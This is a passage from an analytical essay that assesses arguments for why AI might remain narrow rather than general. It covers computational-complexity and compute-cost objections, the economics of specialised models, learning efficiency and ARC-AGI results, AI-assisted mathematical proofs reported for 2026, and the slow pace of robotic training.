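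The blogger Gyges makes a similar objection less formally in *Counting Arguments and AI*, comparing the theorem to the creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. A fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, but nearly all are nonsense that a sensible program would ignore. A phone's autocorrect also has too many possibilities to check one by one, and it works. Gyges is right that programs can use structure to avoid checking every possibility, but wrong to call the number of possibilities the core of the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues use such figures as an illustration, and their proof doesn't depend on them.

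The theorem has two further limits as a forecast. First, it describes how the difficulty grows as situations become more complicated, but not how much computing power a situation of any particular size requires. AGI needs to handle situations only as complicated as those people face, and the theorem does not show whether that would take a thousand chips or more than the world could ever make. Second, the theorem is about resemblance to people. A machine that did every job well by methods no person would use might fail Dr. Ingenia's test and still be an AGI.

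Outsiders can check one prediction by van Rooij and colleagues, that existing AI fails even their very low standard of doing slightly better than chance. This looks wrong for text. A random choice among 100,000 tokens would be right 0.001% of the time, and language models predict the next token correctly far more often. A defender could reply that predicting a token is not the same as behaving like a person in a real situation. That distinction is fair, but it is not part of the theorem's standard.

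### Does being general cost too much computing?

Physical limits are another common reason for expecting AI to stay narrow. A limit on computing restricts how much work machines can do, but it restricts their breadth only if a general system needs more computing than the limit allows. If the limit is L, somebody who expects only narrow AI has to show that

cost of each narrow system ≤ L < cost of a general system.

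Most of the argument about chips concerns only L. If the brain computes as much as Dettmers or Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate, a general system would need a very large amount of computation, but both estimates are far above most others. Van Rooij and colleagues are the only critics discussed here who argue that generality itself creates this need. They say a system for a fixed domain such as chess can run on little computation, while the computation needed to handle open-ended situations grows unmanageably large. Their case depends on the theorem that Guerzhoy disputes.

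An AI system can have many skills without using much computation for each request. Imagine 10,000 specialised models, each with 10 billion parameters, and a program that sends every request to the right one. At one byte per parameter, the models would occupy 100 terabytes, twice the memory of the smallest group of Google's Ironwood chips, but only one would have to run for each request. Adding another thousand skills would take more memory and training, but no more computation per answer.

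A collection of narrow systems would still fall short of AGI. Rapaport expects an AGI to combine and coordinate the skills of most narrow systems, and van Rooij and colleagues add that it must solve arbitrary new problems. Organising a conference, for example, involves negotiation, accounting and design, and some part of the job will be new. The collection would need a component that can combine the systems' work and learn skills none of them has. If generality requires a lot of resources, this component is probably the reason.

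#### The economic case for specialised systems

Companies might prefer specialised AI even if AGI were possible. The cost of an answer rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses, so a model that uses 8 billion costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run as one that uses 200 billion. If processing an invoice costs 5 cents with the large model and 0.2 cents with the small one, spending $500,000 to train the small model for invoices pays for itself after about 10 million invoices. A large bank would buy the specialised model, while a small firm with a few hundred unusual contracts would use the general one.

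Dettmers makes a similar point about specialised machines in factories. The argument explains why narrow systems will remain common, but it doesn't rule out general ones, because rare and changing tasks still have to be done, and building a specialised system for each would not pay.

Falling computing prices also weaken the case for specialised models, unless training them becomes cheaper equally fast. If both models became nine times cheaper to run, which is the slowest annual fall Epoch AI found for a given level of performance, the saving per invoice would shrink to about half a cent. The specialised model would then have to process more than 90 million invoices to recover its training cost.

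### Many skills, but slow learning

A more cautious argument for narrowness is that AI models have many skills but acquire them too inefficiently to be general. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of reasoning, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. On this view, a system that has practised a million tasks may be no more intelligent than one that has practised ten.

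Game-playing programs provided the clearest evidence for this. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argues that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI and compares how much practice several programs needed. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, played about 196 million games of Go against itself. At two hours a game, that is nearly 45,000 years of continuous play. A professional who played ten hours a day for twenty years would finish about 36,500 games, so the program needed more than 5,000 times as many.

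AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from the equivalent of 200 years of play, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it knew. A human beginner has no trouble changing maps. Sublime also reports that in some matches AlphaStar could not tell whether it was winning or losing, and played erratically.

Language models can do a far wider range of tasks than AlphaStar, but they also need enormous amounts of data. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years, while developers train large models on trillions. A released model also normally keeps the same parameters until its developer updates it. It can use what a user tells it during a task, but it doesn't get better at a job through months of experience, as an employee does. A person might learn an office procedure from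 five demonstrations, and if a machine needs five hundred, a small company may never have enough examples to teach it.

This inefficiency matters much less for common tasks. Developers can train a model once and then run a million copies, so even 500 demonstrations are very few per copy. Slow learning is a much greater handicap in work that depends on one company's habits, one patient's history or a problem nobody has seen before. Such work makes up a large part of many jobs, which is why some critics think AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic method of learning.

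Scott Alexander replies in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AI companies have little reason to focus entirely on finding a new paradigm while they can still improve models by scaling the existing one. If scaling stopped working, they would all move their researchers to the search at once. The need for a new paradigm would then delay AGI only until they found one, which might not take long.

Alexander's argument is a good answer to anyone who treats "AGI needs a new paradigm" as if it meant "AGI is many decades away", but it is much less useful for predicting dates. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012, researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024. If these count as the last three paradigms, the gaps were five and seven years, and at a similar pace the next would arrive around 2030. But three examples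 picked in hindsight are a very small sample, and nobody knows whether one more idea would be enough. Armstrong and Sotala criticised earlier forecasters for assuming that the necessary ideas would come on time, and Alexander's argument partly relies on the same assumption.

### What general-purpose models did in 2026

Chollet's tests measure the ability that AI lacks, according to this argument. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends partly on how few actions the player needs compared with a human. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best AI models scored under 1%.

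| Test | Earlier result | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 3%, OpenAI's o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1%, best models, March 2026 | 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra; 79%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | n/a | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra |

These results are strong evidence against the claim that current methods cannot produce systems that learn in unfamiliar settings. The 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows how much a model's performance depends on the software around it, whereas people needed no adapted setup. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the format was public, so part of the gain may reflect practice with this kind of puzzle.

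The test counts only what a player does during the game, so the scores don't show that models have become efficient learners overall. A model that has trained on trillions of words may now work out a new game as quickly as a person. This is the efficiency that matters to an employer, because the cost of the earlier training is spread over every user. A short game cannot measure the separate ability to learn a job over several months.

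Landgrebe and Smith give a good reason for caution about such scores. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. Nearly 60% of these had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions, and several companies' models could reproduce some answers from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses private code and harder problems, leading models scored about 23% at its release, compared with over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the harder problems explain part of this gap, and that bad benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible.

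But they also predict that machines will fail properly renewed tests, because machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. They published this on 9 October 2026. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. No model could have memorised the proof, because it did not exist before. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

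Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is a logic system, where they would expect computers to do well. They could say the same of ARC-AGI-3, whose games follow fixed rules. This answer would defend their claim about complex systems, but not their prediction about unfamiliar sequences. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September illustrates the difference between logic systems and complex systems. The book uses turbulence as an example of a simple complex system that nobody can model. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, but this theorem about the equations doesn't let anyone predict the path of a turbulent stream.

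The strongest evidence against the claim that AI will stay narrow is that these achievements came from general-purpose models. Deep Blue had to be built for chess, and AlphaStar for StarCraft. Anthropic did not build a separate kind of system for number theory, and Claude models also write software, answer questions and solve unfamiliar games. GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100% on the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup, is also a general model, which OpenAI sells for coding and office work.

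No single model did everything. The Riemann proof and the 100% score came from different companies, and in December an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, far more computing than a normal user could afford. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis, before Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end. The models are broad, but their best results required expert direction or exceptional resources. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff give them.

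### Physical work

Physical work remains the clearest gap between AI and the broader definition of AGI. Driving is the best-measured example. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles equal about 20,000 years of driving by an average American motorist, yet several of its cars entered a freeway construction closure in November. Most new drivers would recognise such a closure after a few dozen hours of practice. Driving is also unusually well suited to machines, because a car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot that cooks, repairs pipes or lifts patients has to handle them.

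Landgrebe and Smith think this gap is permanent. They argue that no suitable training data could ever exist for the practical intelligence that people use below consciousness. This claim is too strong, because cameras and sensors can record movement and force, and robots can generate data by practising. But practice is much slower for a robot than for a program that proves theorems. An AI can attempt thousands of proofs at once, and a computer can reject the bad ones with little computation. A robot has to wait for each physical attempt to finish, may break something, and often needs a person to put everything back.

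Suppose a robot needs a million one-minute attempts to learn a task. One robot would need almost two years of continuous practice, while a thousand robots could finish in about 17 hours. At $50,000 each, the thousand robots would cost $50 million. A large company could easily afford that for a common task, but not for each of the thousands of small physical jobs that people do. Skills that transfer from one job to another would greatly reduce the cost. How well skills transfer therefore matters more for forecasting when a physically capable AGI will arrive than any of the impossibility arguments.
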